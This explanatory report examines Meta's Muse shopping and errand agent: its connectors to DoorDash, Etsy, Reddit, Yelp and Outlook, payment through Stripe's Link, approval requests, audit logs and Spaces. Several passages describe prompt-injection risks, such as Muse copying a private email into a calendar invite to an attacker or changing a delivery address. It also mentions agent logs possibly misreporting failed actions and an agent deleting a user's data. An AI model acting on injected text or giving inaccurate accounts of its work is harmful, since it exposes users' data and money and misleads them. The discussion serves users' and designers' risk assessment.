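As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor DoorDash appears to have announced a Muse connector for DoorDash. It is less clear whether Etsy, Reddit and Yelp have connectors, because the known lists of Muse's connectors omit them but are incomplete. It has not been verified whether any of these three companies, or Microsoft, has commented on Muse or made an agreement with Meta about it. Their general rules for outside programs may also have changed since early 2026. Outlook is the most likely of the five to have a prepared connector, because files exported from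 Muse include a skill for it, though the skill doesn't show when the connector became available.

### DoorDash

Most of DoorDash's published APIs are for businesses. The Marketplace API lets a restaurant's software update the menu, receive live orders and mark dishes as unavailable. Access requires DoorDash's approval, and would-be partners must apply to join a waiting list.

The Drive API is for businesses that take orders on their own website or app and want DoorDash to deliver them. For example, a pizzeria's website sends the order details to DoorDash, and a courier delivers the pizza. Neither API lets a program sign in as a customer and order dinner. But if Muse ordered from the pizzeria's own site, a DoorDash courier might still deliver the food.

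In July 2026 DoorDash also began to let shoppers' agents place orders. Co-founder Andy Fang announced dd-cli, a command-line tool that lets an AI agent search restaurants, look for deals and check out. According to iPhone in Canada's *DoorDash’s New Tool Lets AI Order Your Food* (2026), DoorDash offered it only to macOS developers in the United States and Canada, who had to join a waitlist.

Muse can write connectors for services that have a command-line tool, so dd-cli may be its most direct route to a DoorDash order. Few people could use it this way, though, because the user would need a place in the test. Muse also works on a cloud computer, which may not be able to run a tool made for Macs.

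DoorDash also appears to run a server for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A page titled *DoorDash* in a directory of such servers lists an address on DoorDash's own domain and OAuth sign-in for customers. The page describes exploring restaurants, comparing food and planning orders, but it isn't clear whether an agent can also place an order. MCP isn't listed among Muse's ways of connecting, but Muse might still be able to write a program that uses the server, unless DoorDash accepts sign-ins only from agents it has approved.

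### DoorDash's rules for the browser

A customer who has Muse order through DoorDash's website would probably break the company's rules. The *Consumer Terms and Conditions* (2025) allow customers to use the service only by "means explicitly authorized by DoorDash". They also forbid customers to use or collect its content by automated means without written permission, or to let anyone else use their account.

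A user could reply that Muse is a tool, like a blind customer's screen reader, and not another person. The terms partly support this argument, because they define a user as anyone who reaches the service "directly or through tools, services, or other means". Using Muse might then not count as sharing an account, but the user would still have to follow the rule about authorised means, which also applies to the customer's own tools. An agent that orders through dd-cli is less likely to break that rule, because DoorDash made dd-cli for agents.

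DoorDash can suspend or permanently close the account of a customer who breaks these rules. It holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their account. ConductAtlas' *DoorDash Terms of Service*, a summary of the version dated 16 October 2026, says that charges are final once the restaurant has confirmed an order. A customer may therefore have to pay for Muse's mistakes, such as ordering twelve pizzas instead of two.

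The rules on automated use come from the version of DoorDash's terms that took effect on 15 July 2025. They were still in force in May 2026, when ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quoted them in *Prohibition on AI Training and Automated Data Collection*. ConductAtlas's summary of the October version mentions the ban on using DoorDash's content to develop software or train AI, but not the wider ban on automated use. DoorDash may have changed that clause, or the summary may omit it.

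DoorDash's ban on AI training without its written consent could help explain why Meta trained Hatch on an imitation of the site. Press accounts don't give this as Meta's reason, and a simulation also has practical advantages.

### What DoorDash has said about agents

DoorDash told investors in August that shopping by AI agents had yet to make a noticeable difference, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). On 29 October, about seven weeks after Muse's launch, DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, put the total from outside agents at "maybe several hundred orders" since they began operating.

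Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, reported a similar result from Uber. In the week of Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries out of a total of 320 million, or about one in 635,000. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that ordering from Uber Eats takes a customer a median of 90 seconds, which leaves an agent little time to save.

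Xu's figure covers all agents, so it doesn't show how many orders, if any, came from Muse. It may also be too low. DoorDash can easily count orders that arrive through its own tools for agents, but an agent using the website in a browser may look like an ordinary customer. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would still be tiny for a company its size.

DoorDash already delivers items sold on Meta's Marketplace, where people sell things to each other. Under DoorDash's *User Terms* for this service, Meta passes on the orders and a courier takes each item from the seller to the buyer. This arrangement doesn't involve ordering meals through Muse.

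Gopuff, another delivery company, does have an arrangement for Muse. Bussey (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Meta's Muse can now shop for groceries through Gopuff*, that users could order groceries and household goods in a chat and receive them in as little as 15 minutes. Gopuff and Meta had a reason to publicise this, and DoorDash and Meta would have had the same reason to publicise a similar deal.

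Amazon took the opposite course and blocked Muse from its online store in September. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that by late November the companies were discussing an end to the block, and that the main issues were advertising and search. Shops often sell advertisements beside their search results, and these ads are worth less if an agent searches instead of a person. DoorDash sells restaurants a more prominent place in its app, so it could come to share Amazon's concern if agents brought in many more orders.

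### Etsy

Etsy's public API is also mainly for sellers. A shop owner's program can use it to create listings, update stock levels and read incoming orders. A shopper's program can search the items on sale and, if the shopper grants access through OAuth, read their past purchases, but the API has no command for placing and paying for an order.

Suppose a user wants a handmade mug for a sister's birthday. Muse could use the API to find mugs under $40 and check that the user didn't buy her the same one last year. The user would then have to complete the purchase some other way.

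Etsy has let AI companies handle purchases under separate arrangements. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from American Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It used a standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. ChatGPT sent the order and payment details to the merchant's system, which could accept or decline the order. Etsy also helped Google develop a competing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google announced in January 2026.

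Etsy is therefore willing to take orders from agents, but these arrangements don't automatically extend to Muse. Although Muse can pay through Stripe's Link, Etsy still has to accept the order.

The agent could use a browser instead. Etsy's terms of use have long prohibited crawling and scraping, which usually mean using a program to visit or copy large numbers of pages. It is less clear whether that ban covers an agent that opens three listings and buys one mug. DoorDash's rule about authorised means is much clearer.

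### Reddit

Reddit's OAuth system has separate permissions, called scopes, for reading and posting. The "read" scope lets a program fetch posts and comments through a user's account, and the "submit" scope lets it post in the user's name. Voting and private messages have their own scopes. Someone who wants Muse to find out which tents campers recommend needs to grant only "read".

Reddit decides which programs may use its API, so Muse needs Reddit's permission as well as the user's. Since November 2025, Reddit has required new developers to apply for approval, and commercial products need a separate agreement. This makes it harder for Muse to write its own connector, because the user might first have to apply to Reddit as a developer.

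Reddit's fees would probably not stop Meta. In 2023 Reddit set a price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, which forced several popular apps to close because they made billions of requests. If an agent made 50 requests to answer the question about tents, those requests would cost about one cent at that price.

Getting Reddit's agreement could be harder. Reddit let Google and OpenAI use its content under deals made in 2024. It sued Anthropic in June 2025 and the AI search company Perplexity that October, accusing both of taking content without permission. These cases concern copying on a much larger scale than one person's agent reading a discussion about tents. But Reddit's user agreement also restricts automated access without permission, so having the agent use the browser could put the person's account at risk.

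Posting affects other people too, because readers usually assume a comment describes somebody's own experience. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted they had secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debate forum to test whether they could change people's minds. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Those accounts posed as people who did not exist, which is worse than a user asking Muse to draft a reply and checking it before it is posted. An agent that posted on its own would be closer to the Zurich case, even if it used a real person's account.

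Similarly, Reddit's API rules allow a program to submit a vote that a person has decided to cast, but not to decide how to vote.

### Yelp

A program can find a business through Yelp fairly easily, but booking one is much harder. Yelp's Places API returns names, addresses, opening hours, ratings and short excerpts from reviews. A developer pays to use it and receives an API key. The key doesn't give access to a user's Yelp account, so Muse could use it to find a nearby Thai restaurant but not to see which restaurants the user had saved.

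Yelp has a separate API for booking tables, open only to partners it has approved. The API works only for restaurants that take reservations through Yelp. To book, a program checks which tables are free, holds one briefly and then confirms it with the diner's name and contact details.

Muse could find the restaurant on Yelp and book the table another way, either through OpenTable, which it reportedly connects to, or by having Bland's service phone the restaurant. Yelp would then only have to allow the search.

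Yelp's terms forbid accessing the site with robots or other automated means without permission, so Muse's browser faces much the same obstacle as at DoorDash. Yelp does license its information to AI companies. Perplexity, for example, began including Yelp's reviews and business details in its answers in 2024. Such a licence lets a company show Yelp's information but doesn't necessarily allow an agent to book a table.

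### Outlook and its permissions

Of the five services, Outlook is the most open to an agent acting for an ordinary user. Its API is part of Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to mail, calendars and other Microsoft services. Developers can register a program with Microsoft and ask users for permission without first negotiating a partnership.

Other AI companies already offer Outlook connectors. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* lists a Microsoft 365 connector that lets Claude use Outlook. Replit, whose agent builds software from a user's description, has an Outlook connector that can send and receive email and manage calendar events. Meta could build a similar one for Muse.

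Microsoft divides access to a person's mail and calendar into separate permissions, including these:

| Microsoft permission | What the program can do | What it still cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail.ReadBasic | See details such as the sender, subject and date | Read the message itself or open attachments |
| Mail.Read | Read messages and attachments | Change, delete or send mail |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Read, move and delete mail, and save drafts | Send mail |
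| Mail.Send | Send mail as the user | Read the mailbox |
| Calendars.Read | Read events | Create or change events |
| Calendars.ReadWrite | Read, create, change and delete events | Read or send ordinary mail |

When a colleague emails to ask for an hour next week, Muse can use the Mail.Read and Calendars.Read permissions to read the request, find a free hour and suggest a reply in its own chat window. If Muse has only these permissions, the user has to copy the reply into Outlook, because Microsoft's servers will block Muse from sending it. Muse needs Mail.ReadWrite to save the reply in Outlook's drafts folder and Mail.Send to send it.

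Meta's choice between reading and sending corresponds most naturally to Mail.Read alone or Mail.Read with Mail.Send. Mail.ReadWrite doesn't fit either option well, because it lets an agent delete thousands of messages without letting it send any. An agent with no permission to send could have caused the same kind of loss that Summer Yue, the Meta safety leader, suffered when her OpenClaw agent deleted her data.

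Meta's launch announcement doesn't list the Microsoft permissions that Muse requests, so someone who wants Muse only to read can check Microsoft's permission screen for permissions to write or send. An employer may also require an administrator to approve Muse before it can connect to a work account.

A program with read-only access to mail may still be able to send private emails out if it can also edit the calendar. When a program with Calendars.ReadWrite creates an event and adds guests, Microsoft sends them invitations, even if the program doesn't have Mail.Send. A successful prompt injection could make Muse copy a private email into an event description and invite the attacker. Sentinel, Meta's checking program, might stop Muse or ask the user first, but Microsoft's permissions would allow it. Users who only want help finding a free hour can avoid this risk by granting Calendars.Read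 instead.

As with other websites, none of these limits applies if the user signs in to Outlook through Muse's browser.

### The three routes compared

The table shows how Muse might reach each service through a prepared connector, its browser or a connector it writes itself. "Unconfirmed" means a connector may exist.

| Service | Prepared Muse connector | Connector that Muse writes | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
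| DoorDash | None found as of early December 2026 | Possible through dd-cli, for people in the limited test; the business APIs can't place a customer's order | Probably against the 2025 terms without DoorDash's permission |
| Etsy | Unconfirmed | Can search items and read past purchases, but can't check out | Crawling and scraping forbidden; a single purchase is less clear |
| Reddit | Unconfirmed | Can read and post under separate permissions, if Reddit approves the program | Restricted without Reddit's permission |
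| Yelp | Unconfirmed | Can find businesses with a paid key; booking requires partner approval | Forbidden without Yelp's permission |
| Outlook | Likely, because Muse has an Outlook skill; start date unknown | Can read, send and manage the calendar under separate permissions | Technically possible, but without Microsoft's separate permissions; Microsoft's rules on this unconfirmed |

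## How Muse acts and pays on a user's behalf

A connector or browser login often lets Muse do far more in an account than the user wants on a given day. Meta therefore had to decide which steps Muse may take by itself and when it must ask the user first. Meta also needed a way for Muse to pay without holding the user's card.

### What Muse may do alone

Muse can search the web, open pages and compare products without asking for approval. PPC Land, summarising a post by Meta's designers, reports that Muse stops before actions that are hard to undo. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need approval.

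The request appears in the chat as a card with buttons to accept or reject it. Most of Muse works through conversation, but the designers treated these buttons as essential. A reply like "Sounds good" could mean that the user likes a draft or wants Muse to send it, while a button marked "Allow" is much less ambiguous.

Muse can keep working on a long task while the app is closed, and it notifies the user when something changes or when it needs approval. For example, someone could ask it in the evening to find a cheaper hotel and wake up to a request to approve the booking. Because Muse waits for an answer, it won't book a room the user doesn't want, but the room may sell out overnight.

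Users can avoid some of these delays by giving permission in advance. Axios reports that Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. For example, a user might let it accept calendar invitations from family members for a week without approving each one.

Meta advertises Muse as able to fill in forms and negotiate, for instance to sell a car for more or lower a bill. It doesn't specify in its announcement whether Muse asks the user before submitting a form or making an offer. An offer to sell a car for $9,000 is neither an email nor a purchase, but the buyer may rely on it. A form for an insurance quote may include the user's phone number and income, which the user cannot take back once the insurer has them.

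Approval requests can also come from Sentinel, Meta's checking program. Meta says that Sentinel runs separately from Muse and that none of the agent's traffic leaves without Sentinel's approval. If this works as Meta describes, a misunderstood instruction can't cause Muse to skip the check, though Sentinel can still make a wrong decision.

### The record of what Muse has done

Meta promises a "complete audit trail" of everything Muse has done and plans to do. According to PPC Land, users can tap the agent's avatar to see its activity and the permissions they have approved. A Goals tab shows longer projects and the plan for each.

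The planned steps are useful because the user can still stop them. If Muse plans to email six plumbers for quotes and the user has already hired one, the user can see this in the plan and stop the emails. The record of past steps helps the user work out what went wrong, but only after Muse has acted.

The announcement doesn't explain how Meta's software produces the record of Muse's actions, which affects how far users can trust it. If Muse writes the entries itself, it could record that it cancelled a hotel booking when the website had rejected the request. A program that logs the requests and the website's responses would be more reliable. Either way, the hotel's confirmation is better evidence that the booking was cancelled.

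Link, the payment service that Muse uses, logs each transaction an agent makes, so a user can compare Link's list with Muse's. The two are not fully independent, because Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) warn that agents may put inaccurate information into a user's Link history. The bank or card statement is the best check on how much was spent.

### Passwords and card details

Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Credentials, including passwords that people type into Muse's browser themselves, go into secure storage on the agent's cloud computer.

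Meta doesn't describe the mechanism in the announcement, but software of this kind commonly keeps the password away from the language model. For example, the model outputs a request for "the library login", and another program checks that the page belongs to the library and fills in the password. Because the model never processes the password, it can't repeat it in a chat, and an attacker can't trick the model into emailing it to a stranger.

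Hiding the password doesn't limit what Muse can do once it has logged in. A prompt injection that can't steal a shop password might still get Muse to change the delivery address there. The approval requests and Sentinel have to deal with that risk.

Meta promised 1Password support, which would let Muse use logins people had already saved, but gave no date for it. It is unconfirmed whether the support had arrived by early December 2026.

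The same is true of Muse Confidential VM, the encrypted version of the user's cloud computer. Axios reported that Meta was aiming to release it before the end of 2026, so the deadline had not passed in early December. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that until this version is available, Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems is a policy. Meta could break or change that policy without defeating any encryption.

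### Paying through Link

Link, built by the payments company Stripe, stores people's card and bank account details so they can pay without typing them in each time. Stripe says Link has more than 300 million users. Earlier in 2026, Stripe added a wallet for agents, which works with agents other than Muse, such as Grok Bot.

The user first connects Link to the agent. According to The Paypers, this connection uses OAuth, and the agent can then submit a "spend request" to make a purchase. Stripe says that with Muse, the user approves each purchase's total in the chat.

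Muse can pay with the user's saved card or bank account at the more than one million businesses that accept Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card that works once and only for the approved purchase. Meta's announcement mentions only the one-time card, so readers could think Muse uses one everywhere.

A one-time card limits the damage if a shop has a data breach or a fake shop tries to charge the card again, but it doesn't prevent Muse from buying the wrong item.

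Under Stripe's terms, users don't receive the offers, benefits or rewards of their underlying card when Link creates a separate payment method for an agent's purchase. Someone whose credit card gives 3% back on travel could lose $30 by having Muse book a $1,000 trip. Any travel insurance the card normally includes may not apply either.

Meta says Muse has "no visibility" into payment methods. Stripe's terms, which cover all agents, allow Link to share the names and last four digits of a user's cards with the agent or the platform it runs on. Meta probably means that Muse can't see full card numbers. Muse could need the last four digits to ask which card the user wants to use.

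Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code on launch day, found three types of checkout, according to PPC Land. In the first, Muse's browser types card details into the shop's form. The second uses Link, and the third works through Shopify's APIs. Users can also decline all three and finish the purchase on the shop's own website.

Kaziukėnas thought the Shopify checkout was "most likely" Shop Pay, which Meta had said was "coming soon". RetailBoss later described shoppers using Shop Pay inside Muse as part of the Shopify partnership. Shop Pay is therefore probably available now, though it isn't clear whether every user can choose it or at which shops.

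Stripe announced the Muse integration for consumers in the United States. According to Link's website, its agent wallet is available there and coming to other countries, so users in Muse's other markets may have to pay another way.

### One purchase from request to receipt

In a hypothetical purchase based on the process that Meta and Stripe describe, a parent in Ohio wants a waterproof jacket for a nine-year-old for less than $60 including delivery. Muse finds one for $48, plus $6 for delivery, at a small shop that doesn't accept Link.

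| Step | What the parent decides | Who holds which data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The parent connects Link to Muse | Whether Muse may request money through Link | Link holds the full card details and may give Muse the parent's name, contact details, addresses and last four card digits |
| 2. The parent asks for the jacket | The size, the price limit and any other requirements | Muse's cloud computer stores the request, and Meta's model processes it |
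| 3. Muse compares jackets and fills a basket | Nothing, unless Muse asks a question | The shops can see which pages Muse's browser opens |
| 4. Muse asks for approval to spend $54 | Whether to buy the jacket | Link receives the spend request, and Muse adds the step to its activity record |
| 5. Link issues a one-time card and Muse checks out | Nothing further | The shop receives the order, the delivery details and the one-time card number |
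| 6. The shop emails a receipt | Whether the order looks right | The shop and the email provider hold the receipt, while Link and the bank hold records of the payment |

Step 4 is the parent's last chance to stop the order before Muse pays. Stripe's terms define a spend request as the amount of money the agent presents for approval, so the parent could approve $54 without having checked the size. Muse may show the jacket and the size beside the total. If it doesn't, the parent should open the basket before accepting.

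The receipt may be harder to find than usual. Before Muse's launch, Link warned on its help page for agent purchases that the agent might give the shop an email address other than the one saved in Link. The payment should appear on the bank or card statement under a name beginning with "LNKAGNT", followed by the shop's name.

To improve its service, Link may also process the instructions the parent gave Muse. If the parent later disconnects Muse from Link, Muse keeps the personal data it has already received. Disconnecting doesn't cancel approved purchases, and recurring payments may continue, so a user who wants to end a subscription may also need to cancel it with the seller.

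### Who bears the loss when an order is wrong

Suppose the parent asked for a child's jacket and Muse ordered an adult's size. Under Stripe's terms, the parent has to bear the loss as if he or she had placed the order, even if the agent misunderstood or ignored the instructions. The terms explicitly make the user responsible for bugs and "hallucinations", in which a language model makes something up. The main exception is a technical failure on Stripe's side.

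The terms also exclude purchases by a connected agent from Link's protection against unauthorised transactions. So if Muse buys an adult's jacket that a parent never wanted, the parent can't get the money back by arguing that the purchase was unauthorised.

Link's help page has the same rule in plainer language. Link won't review a refund request if an agent chooses a different product, shop or option from the one the user intended. Instead, Link tells the user to contact the "agent platform", which in this case is Meta.

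It is unclear whether Meta would pay for Muse's mistakes. Meta did not promise to do so in its launch announcement, and the relevant clauses of Muse's terms are unconfirmed. Stripe's terms cover only what Stripe owes the user, so they don't prevent a claim against Meta. Before letting Muse make expensive purchases, users should check its terms for clauses on agent errors and limits on Meta's liability.

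The shop is the best place to start. If it accepts returns, the parent can send the jacket back and may lose only the postage. Other problems with the same order would have different outcomes:

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
| --- | --- |
| Muse ordered the wrong size and the parent approved the total | The parent, unless the shop, an insurer or Meta pays |
| Muse ordered the right size but the shop sent the wrong one | The shop |
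| Somebody stole the parcel | The insurer, if the purchase qualifies for protection |
| The payment went through twice | Link may refund it, if the shop won't |
| A payment went through after the parent disconnected Muse | Link may refund it, if the shop won't |

Link decides refunds case by case and caps them at the purchase price or $500, whichever is lower. Users must ask within 120 days. Link may also refund a payment that went through without the user's "biometric approval", such as a fingerprint or face scan. Stripe says Muse's users approve purchases in the chat, but it isn't clear whether they always need a scan too.

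Users can also dispute a charge with their bank or card company. The parent would have a stronger case about a duplicate charge than about the wrong size, because Muse's record would show that they approved the $54 purchase.

### What the purchase protections cover

Meta presented Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. For purchases through Muse, Link's *What's covered with protections?* lists up to $500 per claim for damage, loss or theft, $500 for price protection, $250 for returns without a fee, and $1,000 under a "refund guarantee". Other Link purchases may have the first three protections, but the refund guarantee is added for Muse purchases.

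If the shop charges the parent postage to return the jacket, the return protection may cover it. Guarantees of this type usually pay when a shop refuses to take back an item in good condition, so this one might also cover the jacket itself, even though Link won't review such mistakes. Both depend on the insurer's detailed terms.

But many of the things people might ask Muse to buy don't qualify. Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes perishable goods, tickets of any kind, professional services, used goods, customised items and anything bought for a business. The guarantee would not help if Muse ordered too much fish for a dinner party, booked a flight for the wrong day or bought a handmade mug with the sister's name on it.

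Under Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), even an ordinary item bought with Link may not be covered, because eligibility depends partly on the shop. The user finds out which protections apply only after Muse has paid, when Link sends a confirmation email.

Outside companies provide the insurance, and another firm, Cover Genius, handles the claims. If an insurer refuses to pay, Stripe does not have to pay instead. Stripe can also end the programme at any time. Users who close their Link account lose their cover, except for claims they have already started.

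According to Link's help page, the protections are available wherever Muse is, but Stripe's terms, effective from 8 September, limit them to US residents. The terms are the legal agreement, so users in other countries should not rely on the protections unless Link confirms them for a particular purchase.

### The habit of approving without reading

Although users bear much of the risk, Meta decided not to have Muse ask them before every step, because people who see too many requests start to accept them automatically. Meta executives told Axios that this can undermine safety, and the company's designers compared it to "banner blindness", the way people learn to ignore advertisements on web pages.

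The best-known evidence on how people handle an agent's permission requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Kantra (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, applied the figure to Muse and argued that people who use an agent to avoid busywork will naturally click through its requests.

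The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. If an agent makes 100 requests, seven of them harmful, and the user rejects exactly those seven, the approval rate is 93% and the user has made no mistakes. If 20 of the requests were harmful, the same rate would mean that the user approved at least 13 of them. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to report how many harmful requests users approved, and the article doesn't include that number. The article's observation that attention fell over time is more direct evidence of a problem.

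Muse's requests can be easier to understand than Claude Code's. A programmer may have to work out what a long command will do, while most people can understand "$54 for a jacket". Purchases are also less frequent than commands in a programming session. But a busy user may check only that the price looks right, especially after Muse has bought the correct item ten times in a row.

Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for problems. Watching for problems would be a poor way to supervise Muse's purchases, because Muse often works while the app is closed and a payment takes only a moment.

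Anthropic responded mainly by restricting what Claude Code could do, so that it needed to ask permission less often. It put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could change files in the user's project but had no network access by default. This reduced permission requests by 84%. Anthropic also built an automatic mode in which software approves the safer actions. This mode stops about 83% of "overeager" behaviour.

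Some of Muse's payment system follows the same principle. A one-time card restricted to a $54 purchase should prevent a $540 charge even if the user approved it without reading. Read-only access to email also works whether or not the user is paying attention. Meta can safely ask for approval less often where limits like these are in place. However, they don't stop Muse from buying a jacket in the wrong size, so a request before each purchase is still worthwhile if it shows what Muse is buying as well as the price.

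Link's website also offers the option to approve a budget and let the agent handle the rest. This would suit a weekly grocery order better than a plane ticket, since a mistake with groceries usually costs a few dollars. Stripe's statement that users approve every total suggests that Muse didn't offer budgets at launch.

### Prices and income from purchases

TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) lists Muse's two subscriptions as Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the free version to be enough for most people. If he is right, most users will pay Meta nothing directly.

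Meta is looking to commerce for more revenue, but Axios doesn't quote Wang as saying that the company takes a share of purchases or has decided to. A commission is an obvious possibility. At 5%, Meta would earn $2.40 from the $48 jacket, and a free user who bought $432 of goods a month would bring in $21.60, slightly more than a Power subscriber.

A commission would give Meta a reason to prefer some shops over others. If one shop paid 5% and another paid nothing, Meta would earn more when Muse chose the first, even if the second sold the same jacket for $3 less. A search engine shows several results and labels the advertisements, but Muse may show the user only the jacket it picked. The user wouldn't know that a commission might have affected the choice unless Meta disclosed it.

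## The dashboard and the Spaces that followed

On 6 November 2026, Meta added Spaces to Muse. A Space is a screen in the Muse app for a single task or interest. The user describes the Space in the chat, and Muse builds it. Spaces are meant for projects like planning a wedding, which takes months and involves guest lists and invoices that are hard to keep track of in a long chat.

*Meta's Muse Can Now Build Custom Spaces From a Description* (Blake, 2026) lists Meta's examples, which include a holiday gift tracker, a wedding planner with guests' replies and suppliers' invoices, a trip planner with flights and a daily itinerary, and a trivia game about the user's favourite team. A school dashboard finds events in a school's emails and adds them to the parent's calendar. *Meta 推出 Muse Spaces* (林, 2026) mentions two more for work: a freelancer's board of projects, deadlines and invoices, and a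 single view of a small shop's new orders, customer messages and parcels for the day.

Most of the example Spaces need connected apps, though the trivia game may not. Once a user links the right services, Meta says, Spaces "keep themselves up to date in the background", so a new concert date or a price change appears without the user asking. Muse can also fill a Space with Marketplace listings or posts the user has saved on Instagram. Meta owns both services, so it doesn't need another company's agreement to use them.

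Meta released Spaces everywhere Muse was available, which by then included Canada, Japan and Singapore.

### A resemblance to the August dashboard

In Spaces, as in the Hatch prototype's dashboard, the agent builds each tool from a description, and trip planning is one of the examples for both. Neither Blake nor 林 mentions any statement by Meta that connects the two, so it is unclear whether Spaces are the released version of the dashboard.

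The prototype apparently collected its tools on one page, whereas each Space has its own screen. The two journalists don't list a fitness tracker among Meta's November examples, although a user could presumably ask for one. The August accounts include nothing about background updates, and a tracker is much less useful if people have to fill it in themselves.

Muse had something like the prototype's page before Spaces came out. On 2 October, the product designer Polat (2026) described the app in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* as having one main chat beside places for ideas, goals and the things Muse had made for the user. Meta may have kept the prototype's page in some form for the September release and added Spaces later. Polat admired how few choices the app required. Spaces give people more to arrange, but only those who ask for a Space.

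The best evidence that the dashboard and Spaces have a common origin is a set of files that a user obtained in September, which showed that Meta had already written much of the software for Spaces.

### The files that Muse exported

James (2026), in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, described these files on 22 September, six weeks before Meta announced Spaces. Muse had sent them to his Google Drive from the cloud computer assigned to his agent. James writes on the blog of Mouse, a software company that may benefit from the attention. He reported his findings to Meta and decided not to publish the archive, so others can't check his counts.

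The download was about 2.7 GB compressed and 6.8 GB unpacked. Muse's message gave the compressed size as 2.86 GB, and James hadn't reconciled the difference. The two figures may be the same size in different units. Some programs count a gigabyte as one billion bytes and others as 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.07 billion, and 2.86 divided by 1.07 is roughly 2.7.

The archive included ordinary system software, Muse's internal documentation, its memory files, code for connecting to other services and templates for apps. The name "Hatch" appeared throughout, which is consistent with Sheasha's statement that Meta's programmers still use the name.

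The largest programming project James found was called Spaces. He writes that Muse uses it to build and serve apps. Its main template had a web client, which draws the screen and responds to taps; server functions, which do background work such as saving a new entry; and a small database, which stores the entries. The template also included scripts for changing the database's structure. If someone with a gift tracker later wants a column for delivery dates, a script like this can add it without erasing the gifts already on the list.

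There was also a smaller "static" template. Static pages usually have no server functions or database of their own, so this template might suit a simple page that doesn't need to store data.

James also counted roughly 68 skill directories, most of which contained a file of instructions and a command-line tool or other code. The skills covered Outlook, Google Workspace, Meta's social apps, shopping, travel, health, making media and controlling home devices. Outlook is the only one of the five services from the August reports that he names, though some of the others could be in the travel or shopping groups.

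Two settings files listed services, including Slack, Dropbox, Polymarket, Canva and Klaviyo, that James took to be connectors Meta had not yet released. A week later Meta introduced Muse for Small Business with connectors for Slack and Canva. This gives his account some support, although both would have been easy to guess.

### What the files cannot prove

James writes that the files weren't enough to audit the whole service or to prove anything about Meta's systems outside the one environment. He adds that his list of the Spaces folders shows how Meta organised the project but doesn't explain how all of it works. The internal documentation shows what Meta's staff wrote about Muse, and they could have described a feature before finishing it.

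The presence of a program also doesn't prove that Muse uses it. James found Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, installed among the files, but no code that started it. Meta might likewise have included the Outlook skill for a connector it hadn't yet opened to users. The skill does show that somebody at Meta had prepared for Outlook by 22 September, which the August reports hadn't established.

Folder names are even weaker evidence of where Spaces run. One folder in the Spaces project was called "cloudflare", which is also the name of a company that hosts websites and apps, and another was called "cvm", a common abbreviation for a confidential virtual machine. Meta may run Spaces in several places, or may have been testing the idea. The location matters to users because Meta's promise about advertising covers the data in their VM, and a Space that ran elsewhere might also keep its data elsewhere.

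Finally, the files came from one user's agent in September. Meta had six weeks to change the software before it released Spaces.

### How Muse probably builds a Space

Meta's announcement, as Blake and 林 report it, deals with what the user sees. Together with James's description of the templates and skills, it suggests a process like this for a gift tracker:

1. The user tells Muse whom the gifts are for and how much they want to spend.
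2. Muse copies a template and changes the code, so that the screen has a row for each person and the database has columns for the gift, its price and whether the user has bought it.
3. Muse follows its skills to collect information from connected services, such as an order confirmation in the user's email.
4. The server functions save this information in the database, and the screen displays it.
5. Later, a scheduled job repeats the third and fourth steps.

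The last step is the least certain. The exported documentation included a guide to scheduling, but James doesn't describe a job that refreshes Spaces.

Because a Space has a database, people can tick off items, add notes and make corrections themselves, and according to Blake their changes are still there the next time they open it. With a list in the chat, the user has to ask Muse for a new one when something changes.

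A Space is easier to refresh from some sources than from others. A health app can send a run as a date and a distance, which ordinary code can copy into the database. An airline writes its emails for people, so Muse's language model probably has to read each message to find the flight number. That takes more computing and makes mistakes more likely, because the model could confuse the departure time with the time check-in closes. 林 notes that Meta didn't specify how often Spaces refresh, whether they have usage limits or whether they cost extra.

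### Illustration: a fitness tracker

In a hypothetical example, a woman training for a 10-kilometre race wants to run 25 km a week. She asks Muse for a tracker that shows her weekly distance, her resting heart rate, the days left until the race and her notes about a sore knee.

| Part of the tracker | Access Muse needs | What Muse refreshes without being asked | What goes stale if the connection drops |
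| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly distance | Read workouts in the health app | New runs and the total | The total, which omits later runs |
| Resting heart rate | Read heart-rate data | New readings | The latest reading and any trend |
| Days until the race | None, because she types in the date | The countdown | Nothing |
| Notes about her knee | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The tracker only needs to read the distance of her runs from the health app, so she can refuse Muse permission to change anything there. If the app has a separate permission for routes, she can refuse that too, because a map of her runs would probably show where she lives.

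Suppose the connection fails on Wednesday evening, when she has run 14 km. She runs 6 km on Thursday and 5 km on Saturday, for a total of 25 km, but the tracker still displays 14. If she trusts it, she might run another 11 km on Sunday with a sore knee. The following Monday, the tracker might reset to zero and stay there, however much she runs.

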